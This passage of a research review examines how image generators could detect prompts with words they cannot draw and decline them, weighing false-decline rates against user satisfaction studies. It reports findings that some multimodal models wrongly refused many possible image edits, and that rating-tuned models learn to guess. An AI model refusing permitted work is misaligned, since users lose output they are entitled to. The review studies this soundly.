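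They tested the score on models that draw ImageNet classes. They generated 12,000 images, discarded the 2,000 most uncertain, and measured how closely the rest resembled real photographs as a group, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better). With the UViT model, discarding images at random gave 9.46, BayesDiff gave 9.16 and the new score gave 7.89. The images with the highest uncertainty under the new score were full of artefacts, and it was hard to tell what most of them showed. The remaining set was slightly less varied, partly because some classes had higher uncertainty and so lost more images.

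These models received only class labels they had learned in training, so the test contained no unfamiliar requests. The score also applies to a particular piece of starting noise rather than to a prompt. A designer could rate a prompt by averaging the score over several seeds, but a default image might still pass. If the model still produces the woman with the bird on her head after small changes to its weights, the pictures will be similar and the uncertainty will be low.

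Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *EMoE*, rate the prompt directly. Their method requires a *mixture of experts*, a network in which several components with different weights share the work. They used one that combined four publicly available versions of Stable Diffusion. Normally the network blends the experts' results at each such layer. EMoE instead separates them at the first one, so that a single prompt and a single piece of noise follow four paths. After one denoising step out of 25, it compares the four internal representations, each of which consists of 81,920 numbers:

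U = (1/D) · Σ (over all positions d) Var(m₁,d , m₂,d , m₃,d , m₄,d)

Here D is 81,920 and mᵢ,d is the number at position d on path i. If all four experts agree, U is zero. The measurement happens early enough that a system could decline before drawing a recognisable picture, and Berry and colleagues suggest abstention as a use for it.

The main test of whether EMoE detects unfamiliar prompts used 10,000 captions of everyday photographs, in English and in a machine translation into Finnish. The text-to-image model mostly failed on the Finnish versions. The researchers compared all the pictures with the English captions using the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a text. It averaged 31.39 for the English prompts and 16.41 for the Finnish ones. EMoE separated the Finnish prompts from the English ones with an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.571 for DECU, an earlier method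 based on ensembles, and 0.543 for a score based on how the network divided the work between its experts.

An ordinary language detector would separate Finnish from English far better than that. The result is interesting because EMoE isn't told the prompt's language and could in principle react to any unfamiliar word. Some evidence suggests that it does respond to single words. Of the Finnish prompts containing "pizza", which is the same word in both languages, 46.67% were in the quarter of prompts with the lowest uncertainty. For English pizza prompts the figure was 21.54%.

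The signal was much weaker within English. Berry and colleagues sorted 40,000 English prompts into quarters by uncertainty, and the average CLIP score fell only from 31.58 in the most certain quarter to 31.22 in the least certain. The difference between English and Finnish was about forty times as large. The English prompts were captions of ordinary scenes, so few were likely to be unfamiliar, and the test doesn't show how EMoE would do with rare names or invented words in English.

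The Finnish test also suggests that a check on picture quality wouldn't detect unfamiliar prompts. The pictures for Finnish prompts showed the wrong thing, but they scored slightly higher on an automatic aesthetic measure than the pictures for English prompts, averaging 5.92 out of 10 compared with 5.74. On a measure that also took account of the prompt, the Finnish pictures scored lower, at −2.14 compared with 0.27.

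### The gap between drawing with and without the prompt

Most diffusion models already make two predictions for guidance, one with the prompt and one without it, and a small gap between them might show that the prompt is unfamiliar. If the network has learned nothing about a word, adding that word should hardly change the prediction.

Wang, Tang and Chang (2025), in *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More*, use this gap to pick out weak pictures early, in a method they call CFG-Rejection. They add up its squared size over the denoising steps:

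E = Σ (over steps t) ‖ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)‖²

Here xₜ is the canvas at step t, c is the prompt and ∅ is the empty prompt. The gap tends to shrink in later steps, so the program can stop adding it up after a chosen number of steps and abandon the pictures with the lowest totals.

Among 10,000 images generated from 50 ImageNet classes, the 10% with the largest totals scored 26.57 on a model of human preferences, compared with 26.13 for all the images. The difference was larger on GenEval, a set of 553 prompts that test whether a model can combine objects, colours, numbers and positions. Randomly chosen images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance scale of 9 scored 43.2%. Choosing the four images out of 20 with the largest totals raised the score to 46.4%, and computing the totals from only about the first 20 of the 50 steps raised it to 47.9%. With totals from all the steps, the score on prompts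 for two objects rose from 37.3% to 50.1%, but the score on prompts that specified a number of objects fell from 35.8% to 33.3%.

Wang and colleagues did not test the method on default images, and their selection method cannot abstain. It ranks pictures against each other, so it keeps four out of 20 even if all 20 are wrong. To decline a prompt, a system would need a fixed threshold that means the same for every prompt, which is harder because the size of the gap depends on everything in the prompt. In the request for *pagpag* on a candlelit kitchen table, the kitchen, the table and the candles would all produce a large gap, whatever the model did with *pagpag*.

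A possible remedy is to compare the predictions for the full prompt and for the same prompt without the doubtful word. This would isolate the word's effect but require a third prediction per step. A large effect wouldn't prove that the model knows the word, because "snudgeoid" must have had a substantial effect to produce 16 robots.

A very large gap can also be a bad sign. In the Conf-Gen experiment, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues treated it as evidence that the model was copying a training picture, and they avoided the kind of image that CFG-Rejection is designed to keep. The two findings are compatible, since a model that has memorised a picture follows the prompt very closely, but a designer can't assume that a larger gap is safer.

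### Predicting that something will be missing

In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) use *hallucination* to mean that an object the user asked for is missing, whereas the word usually refers to things a model invents. When a prompt named four objects, two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2, drew all of them only 27% and 31% of the time, respectively.

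Their system, HEaD+, is designed to detect missing objects while the model is still generating the image. First, a language model lists the objects in the prompt. At a chosen generation step, the program collects a *cross-attention map* for each object, which shows how strongly each part of the image responds to that word. It also forecasts the finished image by removing all the remaining noise in a single step. A small network uses the maps, the forecast and a CLIP vector for each object's name to predict whether that object will appear. If any object is likely to be missing, the program restarts with a new seed.

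To train the network, Betti and colleagues generated nearly 45,000 pictures from 4,100 prompts, with 11 seeds each. An object detector labelled which objects were present. The results depend on how long the system waits before it decides:

| Step, out of 50 | Incomplete pictures stopped | Complete pictures allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.2% | 90.2% |
| 16 | 64.4% | 93.6% |
| 25 | 77.0% | 93.4% |

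At step 25, the forecast of the finished picture was more useful than the attention maps. The share of incomplete pictures that were stopped fell from 77.0% to 62.4% without the forecast, but only to 74.8% without the attention maps.

HEaD+ comes closer than CFG-Rejection to what an abstaining system needs because it checks each requested object separately, so the kitchen furniture in an image would not hide a missing *pagpag*. But Betti and colleagues didn't test it on default images either, and an unfamiliar word would have to be handled correctly at several steps. The language model has to list it as an object, CLIP has to give it a meaningful vector, and, for training, the object detector has to be able to detect the object. A name such as Tzivani Rhekai could fail at any of these steps.

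Trying a new seed makes sense when the model knows every object in the prompt but has left one out. For 80% of prompts with four objects, at least one of the 11 seeds gave a complete picture. A new seed will rarely help if the model has never learned a word in the prompt, so a system could decline after several seeds fail. However, it would sometimes mistake a difficult prompt for an unfamiliar one. Even with a perfect detector, declining after 11 failures would have rejected the other 20% of the four-object prompts, most of which presumably contained only familiar things.

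### Checking the words before drawing

A check on the prompt alone could run before the image model starts. *Detecting and Mitigating Incoherent Input of Latent Diffusion Models* (Kuhn et al., ICIP 2025) addresses the related problem of incoherent input. Simonen and colleagues cite it when discussing users who type incoherent prompts by mistake.

Incoherent and unfamiliar prompts only partly overlap. A string such as *aölkjnewjbtn* is both. But *hevonen* is a real word, and "Shelan Creswell" looks like an ordinary name, so a check for incoherence should let both through. Of the six categories in the Midjourney study, the check would be most likely to catch corrupted words and odd syllables, and least likely to catch names and foreign words. It could also reject misspelt prompts that the image model would have handled well.

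Misspellings can be hard to detect from the picture. Franchi and colleagues added spelling and grammar mistakes to familiar prompts and used PUNC's precision to separate these from the originals. With BERTScore, the average AUROC was 74.0%. With ROUGE-L it was only 34.1%, which means that ROUGE-L tended to rate the correctly spelt prompts as more uncertain. ROUGE-L was the best measure for missing knowledge in their tests, but one of the worst for typing errors. A spelling checker would detect these errors more directly.

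A language detector could send Finnish prompts to a translator. A company that has its own training captions could also count how often each word or name occurs in them and flag the rare ones. This count would directly measure one kind of unfamiliarity, but it would miss common words that the model links to the wrong thing. It would also have to treat full names as units, since "Kirk" and "Kirkson" might each be common even if no caption mentions Kirk Kirkson. None of the studies described here measured how well a word count predicts default images.

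### A bank of known default images

A more direct method would be to collect a model's default images and compare each new picture with them. This proposal is untested, and Simonen and colleagues describe detecting default images during use as an open problem.

They tried grouping similar pictures by comparing pixels, LPIPS and two other standard measures of image similarity, and CLIP gave the most coherent groups. They have also published the images from their large search. A designer could use the clusters of recurring images as a first bank, after people had removed the ones that suit their prompts. The program would then find the closest image in the bank to each new picture and flag the picture if the two were similar enough.

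The program would have to compare the prompts as well. A user who asks for a woman with a bird on her head should get one, even if the result is nearly identical to a known default image. A match should count only if the prompt is unrelated to the motif.

Random seeds are the main obstacle, because a bank of a few known motifs would miss most of the default images that random seeds produce. One solution is a bigger bank, built from many unfamiliar prompts with many seeds each. Another, which might take less compute, is to use one fixed seed for the check, since Simonen and colleagues found that default images recur most reliably when every run uses the same seed. The system could make a hidden test picture from each prompt with that seed and compare it with a bank made with the same seed. If the prompt passed, the user would still get a picture from a random seed.

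A fixed seed can make even unrelated pictures more alike, so the designer would need to measure how similar the test pictures for familiar prompts are to those in the bank, and set the threshold above that level. The designer would also need to rebuild the bank for most major versions of the model, although Midjourney 3 and 4 shared some motifs.

Instead of a fixed bank, a service with many users could keep the CLIP vectors of recent pictures and their prompts, and flag a new picture when its nearest neighbours came from unrelated prompts. This applies the definition of a default image one picture at a time, and the collection would update itself when the model changed. But chance resemblances would become more common as the collection grew.

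Either version could find only failures that recur, so it would probably miss a polished but wrong mascot or a plate of noodles instead of *pagpag*. PUNC or an object check would be more likely to catch those errors.

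## How many good prompts would be declined?

An AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it doesn't show how many of a service's users would get no picture. To find that number, a designer has to pick one threshold and count the prompts declined. Franchi and colleagues also report an error rate at a single threshold for each of their methods. They didn't run PUNC, their caption check, as a gate in a working service, but its measured error rates and an assumed share of unfamiliar prompts are enough for an estimate.

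### Which prompts does the error rate count?

Franchi and colleagues report PUNC's FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that recognises 95% of positive cases. On microscopy prompts, with ROUGE-L recall and averaged over four image models, it is 40.78%. They don't say whether the positive cases are the familiar prompts or the unfamiliar ones. If they are the familiar ones, the gate would decline 5% of familiar prompts and still serve 40.78% of unfamiliar ones. If they are the unfamiliar ones, a gate that catches 95% of unfamiliar prompts would also decline 40.78% of familiar ones, too many for the gate to be practical.

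Their precision-recall figures point to the first reading. Random guessing gives an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) roughly equal to the positives' share of the test set. The texture test had 20,000 familiar prompts and 5,000 unfamiliar ones, so guessing would give about 80% if the familiar prompts are the positives and about 20% if the unfamiliar ones are. PUNC did slightly better than guessing on textures, with an AUROC of 57.01%, and its AUPR was 82.44%, so the positives must be the familiar prompts.

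The same check gives the opposite result for methods that compare pictures with pictures. 2XDM, for example, had an AUROC of 52.37% and an AUPR of 23.50% on textures. The paper prints all FPR95 figures in one column, but PUNC's don't seem comparable with the others. DDPM-OOD's FPR95 of 81.56% on microscopy, using pixels, would mean declining more than four-fifths of the familiar prompts to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

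### PUNC at one threshold

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts and 5% of them are unfamiliar, all about microscopy. The gate declines 5% of the 9,500 familiar prompts, which is 475, and 59.2% of the 500 unfamiliar ones, which is 296. In total, it declines 771 prompts, or 7.7%, and only 38% of those declines are correct. Unfamiliar prompts fall from 5% of the prompts received to 2.2% of the prompts served (204 of 9,229).

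In general, let u be the unfamiliar share of all prompts, f the share of familiar prompts that the gate declines and h the share of unfamiliar prompts that it catches. Then

share declined: D = (1 − u) · f + u · h

share of declines that are right = u · h / D

unfamiliar share of served prompts = u · (1 − h) / (1 − D)

With u and f both at 5%, the three test sets give these rates:

| Unfamiliar subject | Unfamiliar prompts caught | All prompts declined | Declines that are right | Unfamiliar share of served prompts |
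|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 59.2% | 7.7% | 38% | 2.2% |
| Remote sensing | 50.7% | 7.3% | 35% | 2.7% |
| Textures | 10.6% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The gate declines the same 475 good prompts in every row because the threshold fixes that number. For each unfamiliar prompt it catches, it declines 1.6 good ones on microscopy, 1.9 on remote sensing and 9 on textures.

The share of declines that are correct is also the break-even penalty for declining, in Chow's terms. If a bad image has a penalty of 1 and a good one 0, this gate has a lower total penalty than serving everything only when the penalty for declining is below 0.38 on microscopy or 0.10 on textures.

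### When unfamiliar prompts are rarer or more common

The 5% is an assumption. It is close to the share of potential default images that Simonen and colleagues found among short prompts, which is only a rough guide. Here is the same gate with other shares:

| Unfamiliar subject | Unfamiliar share of all prompts | All prompts declined | Declines that are right | Unfamiliar share of served prompts |
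|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 1% | 5.5% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Remote sensing | 1% | 5.5% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Textures | 1% | 5.1% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Microscopy | 20% | 15.8% | 75% | 9.7% |
| Remote sensing | 20% | 14.1% | 72% | 11.5% |
| Textures | 20% | 6.1% | 35% | 19.0% |

The detector is equally accurate in both halves of the table. But when only 1% of prompts are unfamiliar, familiar ones outnumber them 99 to 1, so if the gate declines one in twenty familiar prompts, most of the prompts it declines are familiar. A service for pathologists or map-makers might resemble the 20% rows. The 1% rows may be closer for a general service whose image model can search the web. Wang and colleagues, who built the benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, found that GPT-Image-2 scored only 0.1 points lower on those prompts than on ordinary ones, which they attribute to live search behind OpenAI's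 interface.

A better detector has limited benefit if it still declines 5% of familiar prompts. If 5% of prompts are unfamiliar, even a detector that caught all of them would be right in only 51% of its declines. If 1% are unfamiliar, it would be right in 17%. Franchi and colleagues got the best results in their supplement by averaging the BERTScore recall of captions from three vision-language models, with PixArt-Σ as the image model. This method caught 92.4% of microscopy prompts, 66.3% of remote sensing prompts and 46.3% of texture prompts. If 5% of prompts were unfamiliar, its declines would be right 49%, 41% and 33% of the time, respectively, with microscopy close to the 51% maximum.

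The other way to improve the gate is to set a threshold that declines fewer familiar prompts. If 1% of prompts are unfamiliar, a gate that declines 0.6% of familiar prompts must catch 59% of the unfamiliar ones for half its declines to be right. Loosening the threshold on the same score can only lower the number it catches, and we can't tell from FPR95 by how much.

### What real prompts would change

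These rates come from older open models. The unfamiliar prompts also cover whole domains, whereas a typical user's problem is one unfamiliar word in an otherwise ordinary request. Caption recall can easily miss a single wrong word, so the catch rate for such prompts may be closer to the rate in the texture row than to the one in the microscopy row.

The arithmetic also simplifies by counting every unfamiliar prompt as a bad image and every familiar prompt as a good one. The models may draw some satellite views well, and they fail on many familiar prompts. A caption check would tend to flag those failures, so some of the 475 "good" prompts would have produced a bad picture anyway.

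Long prompts add another complication. The model never receives the text past its length limit, so the picture can lack things the model is able to draw. According to the supplement, three of the four image models accept at most 77 tokens (words or word fragments), while PixArt-Σ accepts up to 300. This may be partly why PUNC worked best with PixArt-Σ.

One small test in the supplement comes closer to single unknown names. The researchers used the vision-language model Molmo to judge whether a picture showed a named G7 leader, and first tested it on a small sample of web photographs. Molmo recognised every photograph of five of the seven leaders, but only 73% of those of Giorgia Meloni and 33% of those of Fumio Kishida. A gate that relied on Molmo would therefore reject about two-thirds of correct pictures of Kishida. It would also accept some incorrect pictures, since only 55% of the photographs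 that Molmo identified as Olaf Scholz showed him.

### Measured refusals of impossible edits

*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured wrongful refusals in a related task, image editing. It tested models on 1,050 pairs of edits, each with one possible edit and one impossible one, such as coating the rear spoiler of a car that has no spoiler. Under ordinary instructions, none of the eight models that both read and generate images refused more than 1.7% of the impossible edits. Reminding them that they were allowed to refuse made them refuse more, but several also refused many of the possible edits.

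The last column below applies the 5% assumption to some of the measured rates. The researchers counted a written refusal even if the system drew an image afterwards.

| System | Impossible edits refused | Possible edits refused | Refusals that would be right at 5% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkMorph, with the reminder | 57.5% | 35.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B reading requests for a separate image model, with the reminder | 83.6% | 27.8% | 14% |
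| Qwen3-VL-8B in the same role, without the reminder | 53.9% | 1.0% | 74% |
| VisTA-BAGEL, trained to refuse | 93.0% | 0.8% | 86% |

Qwen3-VL-8B caught a smaller share of microscopy prompts than PUNC did, but its refusals would be right about twice as often because it wrongly refused 1% of requests, compared with 5% for PUNC.

VisTA-BAGEL was trained on 38,224 pairs of possible and impossible edits in the same seven categories as the test. It completed 74.3% of the possible edits, compared with 72.0% for a version trained only on possible ones, so learning to refuse didn't make it worse at editing.

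The 93.0% and 0.8% figures shouldn't be used to forecast results for unfamiliar prompts. Shi and colleagues call an edit impossible only if no model could produce a valid picture, and the input image usually contains the evidence. Whether a word is unfamiliar, however, depends on the image model. To train the same behaviour for unfamiliar words, a developer would need pairs of words, one that the model can draw and one that it can't.

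### Computing cost

The detection methods also differ greatly in how much computing they need. Franchi and colleagues estimate that DDPM-OOD needs about 50 times as many network calls as generating a single picture, so screening 10,000 prompts would take about as much computing as generating 500,000 pictures. 2XDM generates two pictures per prompt, while PUNC generates one and adds a captioning call.

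Comparing more pictures doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. With PixArt-Σ and a pixel comparison, going from two pictures to seven raised the AUROC from 56.5% to 64.5% on remote sensing but lowered it from 35.4% to 33.0% on microscopy. Comparing two pictures by their CLIP vectors raised the microscopy figure to 62.8%, still far below PUNC's.

PUNC's captioning step adds computation. Molmo, the captioning model, has seven billion parameters, and its published sample captions are around 100 words long. With a one-step image model such as SDXS, captioning may well take longer than generating the picture, and the best results above need three captions per picture. PUNC also has to finish a picture before declining it, so at the microscopy setting the service generates about 1.08 pictures for every one it delivers.

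Stopping early could recover part of that waste. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained small probes that read a network's internal signals after 20% of the denoising steps and predict how automatic judges would score the finished picture. For Stable Diffusion 2, the rank correlation with the final score was 0.99 for ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and 0.71 for the CLIP score. If a service starts N pictures, checks them after a fraction η of the steps and continues with only K, the cost relative to finishing them all is about

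η + (1 − η) · K/N

Finishing one picture out of five takes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 of the full computation, a saving of 64%. An abstaining service would save much less because it would finish nearly every picture. At the microscopy setting it finishes 92.3% of them, which by the same formula saves about 6%. If 20% of prompts were unfamiliar, it would save about 13%. The last two figures assume that the early check is as accurate as PUNC on unfamiliar prompts, but Guo and colleagues trained and tested their probes on captions of everyday scenes.

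Systems that restart after a failure gain more. Betti and colleagues, whose detector looks for missing objects, simulated repeated attempts until a complete picture appeared. Checking at step 5 of 50 cut total time by 37.7%, and checking at step 25 cut it by 14.2%. With their earlier, less accurate detector, checking at step 25 made the process 11.7% slower.

Other work also finds that the outcome is visible early. *Keystone* (2026) reports that blurry previews already show which objects will appear and where. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a video's final quality can largely be predicted from about the first 10 of 50 steps. The check took 39 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the time one step takes. Previews like these might let a captioner judge a picture before it is finished.

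### Why each model version needs a new threshold

A threshold is a raw score, and the same score means something different for another image model. Franchi and colleagues set the 95% point separately for each model, yet PUNC caught 83% of microscopy prompts with PixArt-Σ and 45% with SDXS. A designer who reused one model's threshold for the other would not know how many familiar prompts it declined or how many unfamiliar ones it caught.

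Changing the captioner can reduce detection as much. Using the same ROUGE-L measure, Franchi and colleagues caught on average 59% of microscopy prompts with Molmo, 31% with LLaVA-Next and 2% with Llama 3.2 Vision. At 2%, the gate declines familiar prompts more often than unfamiliar ones. LLaVA-Next may have done worse than Molmo partly because it also wrote the unfamiliar prompts. For one picture of a tissue sample, its caption repeated much of the prompt almost word for word, while Molmo described red ovals with white patterns.

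New versions of a generator can also handle prompts that earlier versions could not. Wang and colleagues use a language model to decide when to search the web for an image generator. They describe its search policy as miscalibrated after they trained the generator further, because it still looked up things that the generator had since learned. Needless searches lowered Qwen-Image-2's score on prompts it could already handle from 70.7 to 60.4 out of 100 when the system searched for every possible gap that the language model flagged. Retraining the language model took about 32 GPU-hours.

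Resetting a threshold is simpler than that. With 1,000 familiar prompts, a designer can set it to decline 5% and expect the true rate to be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. OpenAI charges 21 cents for a high-quality GPT Image 2 picture, so the test pictures would cost about $210. The unfamiliar prompts take more work because someone has to find out which words the new version still can't draw. Guo and colleagues generated 500,000 pictures for each image model, so a probe like theirs would cost far more to renew.

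A new version of the model that learns more words also lowers the share of prompts that are unfamiliar. If an update halved that share from 5% to 2.5% and the gate otherwise worked as before, the share of microscopy declines that are correct would fall from 38% to 23%. The gate would decline slightly more good prompts than before and prevent half as many bad pictures.

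## Would users prefer a refusal, a question or a default image?

The PUNC estimates give the number of good prompts declined for each bad picture prevented. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how users feel about getting a default image or no picture. One small survey measured reactions to default images, and the evidence on refusals comes from chatbots.

### The survey of 48 people

Simonen and colleagues recruited 48 people aged 21 to 68 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most knew image generators well. Each participant saw four pictures, with a prompt beside each, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7.

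Midjourney made two of the pictures from prompts that differed from the ones participants saw. One displayed prompt described a woman in a white dress with a black raven on her head, but the researchers had replaced "raven" with "Greagoft" before generating the picture. The result looked almost as if a raven could be there. For the other picture, they had replaced "leaves and flowers" with a made-up word, and the mismatch was easier to see. The third picture came from the same prompt that participants saw. The fourth was a default image, shown with the prompt that had triggered it.

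| Picture | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches its prompt | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Subtle mismatch (the raven) | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Noticeable mismatch (the leaves and flowers) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Default image | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The researchers also compared the odds that a participant was satisfied (5 to 7) rather than dissatisfied (1 to 3). These odds were 16.2 times as high for the matching picture as for the default image, and 10.7 times as high for the subtle mismatch as for the noticeable one. Both differences were statistically significant. To illustrate the first, if two people were satisfied with the matching picture for each one who was dissatisfied, about eight would be dissatisfied with the default image for each one who was satisfied.

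The matching picture scored 2.2 points higher than the default image, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points for the 48 raters. That margin covers only the choice of raters. The survey used one picture of each kind, and the pictures also differed in subject and style, so another default image might have scored 1.5 or 3.5. A more attractive matching picture might have scored well above 4.6, since the picture without a proper raven scored 4.9.

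The participants also had not written the prompts. Someone who needs a raven for a book cover would probably mind more if it were missing than a stranger paid to look at the picture for a few seconds. But a user who types a name they have just invented may have no fixed picture in mind. Simonen and colleagues give the example of "modernika", for which Midjourney returned a default image that could pass for a fantasy character called Modernika. They suggest that people may make up a connection between a picture and a prompt, especially if the picture is attractive.

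The survey measured the drawbacks of returning a default image but not those of abstaining, because it had no condition in which the system declined.

### How well would a refusal have to score?

Suppose users would give a refusal message an average rating of *a* on the same scale, and let p be the chance that a prompt will produce a default image. If the system returns a picture, the expected rating is

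4.6 · (1 − p) + 2.4 · p = 4.6 − 2.2p

Declining gives *a*, so the system should decline when

p > (4.6 − a) / 2.2

This is Chow's rule with satisfaction in place of penalties, and the right-hand side corresponds to d, Chow's penalty for declining. If a refusal scores 3.5, the system should decline when the chance of a default image exceeds 50%. If a refusal scores 4.0, the threshold falls to 27%. If a refusal scores less than 2.4, the system should never decline, because users would prefer a default image to a refusal.

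The margin of error also makes the threshold uncertain. With a = 3.5 and 4.6 held fixed, the threshold would be 0.73 if the true gap were 1.5 points and 0.38 if it were 2.9.

In practice, p isn't known for each prompt, but the share of a gate's declines that are correct gives the average p among the prompts it declines. For PUNC on microscopy prompts, with 5% of all prompts unfamiliar, that share was 38%. Without the gate, the declined prompts would have produced pictures with an average rating of 4.6 − 2.2 × 0.38, or about 3.8. Abstaining therefore raises average satisfaction only if users rate a refusal above 3.8. The table gives the same calculation for other gate settings.

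| Unfamiliar prompts | Declines that are right | Rating a refusal must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopy, 1% of all prompts | 11% | 4.4 |
| Microscopy, 5% | 38% | 3.8 |
| Microscopy, 20% | 75% | 3.0 |
| Textures, 5% | 10% | 4.4 |

These figures are only illustrative because they combine ratings of four Midjourney pictures with detection rates for older open models and an assumed share of unfamiliar prompts. They also assume that every unfamiliar prompt produces a default image. If half of them instead produced pictures like the one with the missing raven, which people liked, the bad pictures would average 3.65 and a refusal would have to score above 4.2.

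A gate would change a whole service's average rating only slightly, whether users liked or disliked refusals. With 5% of prompts unfamiliar, the average without a gate is 4.49. The microscopy gate would lower it to 4.39 if users rated refusals at 2.4, the same as a default image, and raise it to 4.56 if they rated refusals as highly as a matching picture. Few users would notice the difference apart from the 7.7% whose prompts were declined.

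Ratings given a few seconds after seeing a picture also leave out later harm, such as when a teacher prints a worksheet with a picture of the wrong animal. A user who can't recognise the error might rate a wrong picture highly even if it is the worst outcome for them.

### What chatbot users think of refusals

The closest evidence on *a* comes from Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, because the refusals in their experiment were about missing knowledge. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions with a chatbot's replies. Some replies were correct, some were wrong, and in four of the five groups either two or four were refusals. Each refusal was a single sentence saying the system was unable to answer. In two groups it also gave a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted.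 Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, without a reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, without a reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group, participants were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers. Putting the second row into the formula above gives (3.77 − 1.91) / (3.77 − 2.99), or about 2.4. A probability can't exceed 1, so a chatbot designed only to maximize these ratings would never decline.

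Giving a reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. It raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when two of 18 replies were refusals. When four were, the gain was 0.18 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The microscopy gate declines 7.7% of all prompts, which is below the two-in-18 rate of 11%, but a user who often writes unusual prompts would see many more refusals.

The result doesn't carry over directly to default images because the wrong answers in this experiment were plausible. Participants rated the accuracy of wrong answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for correct ones, so they had doubts but often couldn't tell that an answer was wrong. A user who asks for a plate of food and gets a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face can easily see the mistake. The plausible wrong answers are more like the picture with the almost-raven, or a polished picture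 of the wrong mascot.

The two studies can be roughly compared by converting the ratings from the 1-to-5 scale to the 1-to-7 scale. The 1.91 for a rare, explained refusal becomes about 2.4, which is what the default image scored, and a refusal without a reason would score about 1.3. This suggests that users would find a rare, explained refusal about as satisfying as a default image and an unexplained one less satisfying. Both refusals fall far below the 3.8 that the microscopy gate needs. But different people rated different things in the two studies, so the match may be a coincidence.

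Some of the other results are better for abstention. When participants rated the system as a whole, on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, the five groups didn't differ significantly. The average rating was 0.09 points higher for the system that never refused, and the data rule out a difference much larger than 0.3 on the five-point scale. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty clearly preferred the system that always answered. Participants also tended to agree that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, with an average of 4.1 out of 5, even though they disliked being refused themselves.

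Nahar and colleagues tested whether users infer that a system that sometimes declines is surer of the answers it does give, but participants rated those answers as no more accurate than answers from a system that never refused. An image service that declined doubtful prompts might therefore have to tell users that its other pictures had become more reliable, because they wouldn't infer this themselves.

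They also warn that developers often tune models on human ratings, so if people rate a wrong answer above a refusal, the model learns to guess. Image generators tuned on ratings that compare only pictures would have a similar problem, because those ratings give no credit for declining.

### What chatbot users do after a refusal

Ratings may not predict behaviour. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversation logs to estimate whether people stop using a chatbot after a refusal. Because language models are partly random, they sometimes refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared conversations that began with very similar prompts and checked whether the user wrote again after the first reply. If chance alone decided which users got a refusal, any difference in how often refused and answered users wrote again is the effect of refusing.

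The logs covered 15 models, some of them in more than one set of conversations, and 13 combinations of model and conversation set had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. One of them had an estimated increase of 8.2 points, with a very wide margin of error. Kireyev attributes the increase to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request.

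Users of an image service would probably retry too, since people already reword prompts routinely when making pictures. This habit also makes the measure hard to apply to images. A user who stops after one picture may be disappointed or may have got what they wanted.

People who compare answers side by side penalise refusals heavily. Kireyev cites a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous chatbots and pick the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of comparisons, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. These votes don't measure how satisfied users would have been if they had seen only the refusal.

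Both results are about policy refusals. Kireyev analysed only prompts that a moderation tool had flagged as carrying some risk, and Pasch's figure covers refusals in which the chatbot objected to the request. Refusals for lack of ability are rare in research of this kind. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked (2026)*, 70% of the model replies that did not comply gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited a lack of ability.

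The refusals in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues scored only 1.2 when they gave no reason, even though they weren't moral objections. That weakens the argument that people might take "I don't know this word" better than a moral objection because it doesn't criticise them. A stronger argument for a higher *a* is that an early refusal saves the user from waiting, and perhaps paying, for a picture.

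*Let Them Down Easy! (2025)* tested several ways for a chatbot to handle requests that its safety rules restrict. Participants disliked flat refusals most, minded explained ones less, and reacted least negatively when the chatbot helped with part of the request. An image service could similarly draw the kitchen table and the candles, and say that it couldn't draw *pagpag*.

A service could measure *a* directly without much difficulty by randomly returning a picture, a refusal that names the word, or a question when a user's own prompt contains an unfamiliar word. If the ratings were as spread out as those for the default image, detecting a half-point difference between two options would take about 230 people per option. The service should also record whether users eventually got the picture they wanted, because that matters more than their reaction to the first reply.

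### When users want the default image

Some users don't want the system to decline even if it can't interpret a word. Simonen and colleagues note that people deliberately use invented terms and unusual phrasing to get unfamiliar results from a model, and that some artists add words to make the picture less predictable. For these users, a strange picture of a woman with a bird on her head is a success. The researchers expect that communities might discover recurring motifs and share them as creative resources.

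A default image is currently the only sign a user gets that the model hasn't understood the prompt, and an experienced user who recognises one knows to try other words. A refusal would show the failure more clearly, but the user would lose any ideas the picture might have given them.

Relying on default images could also limit creativity. Simonen and colleagues expect them to be more common for original prompts than for conventional ones. If so, the people trying hardest to make something new get the most generic pictures, and some may settle for an attractive one instead of working towards what they had in mind.

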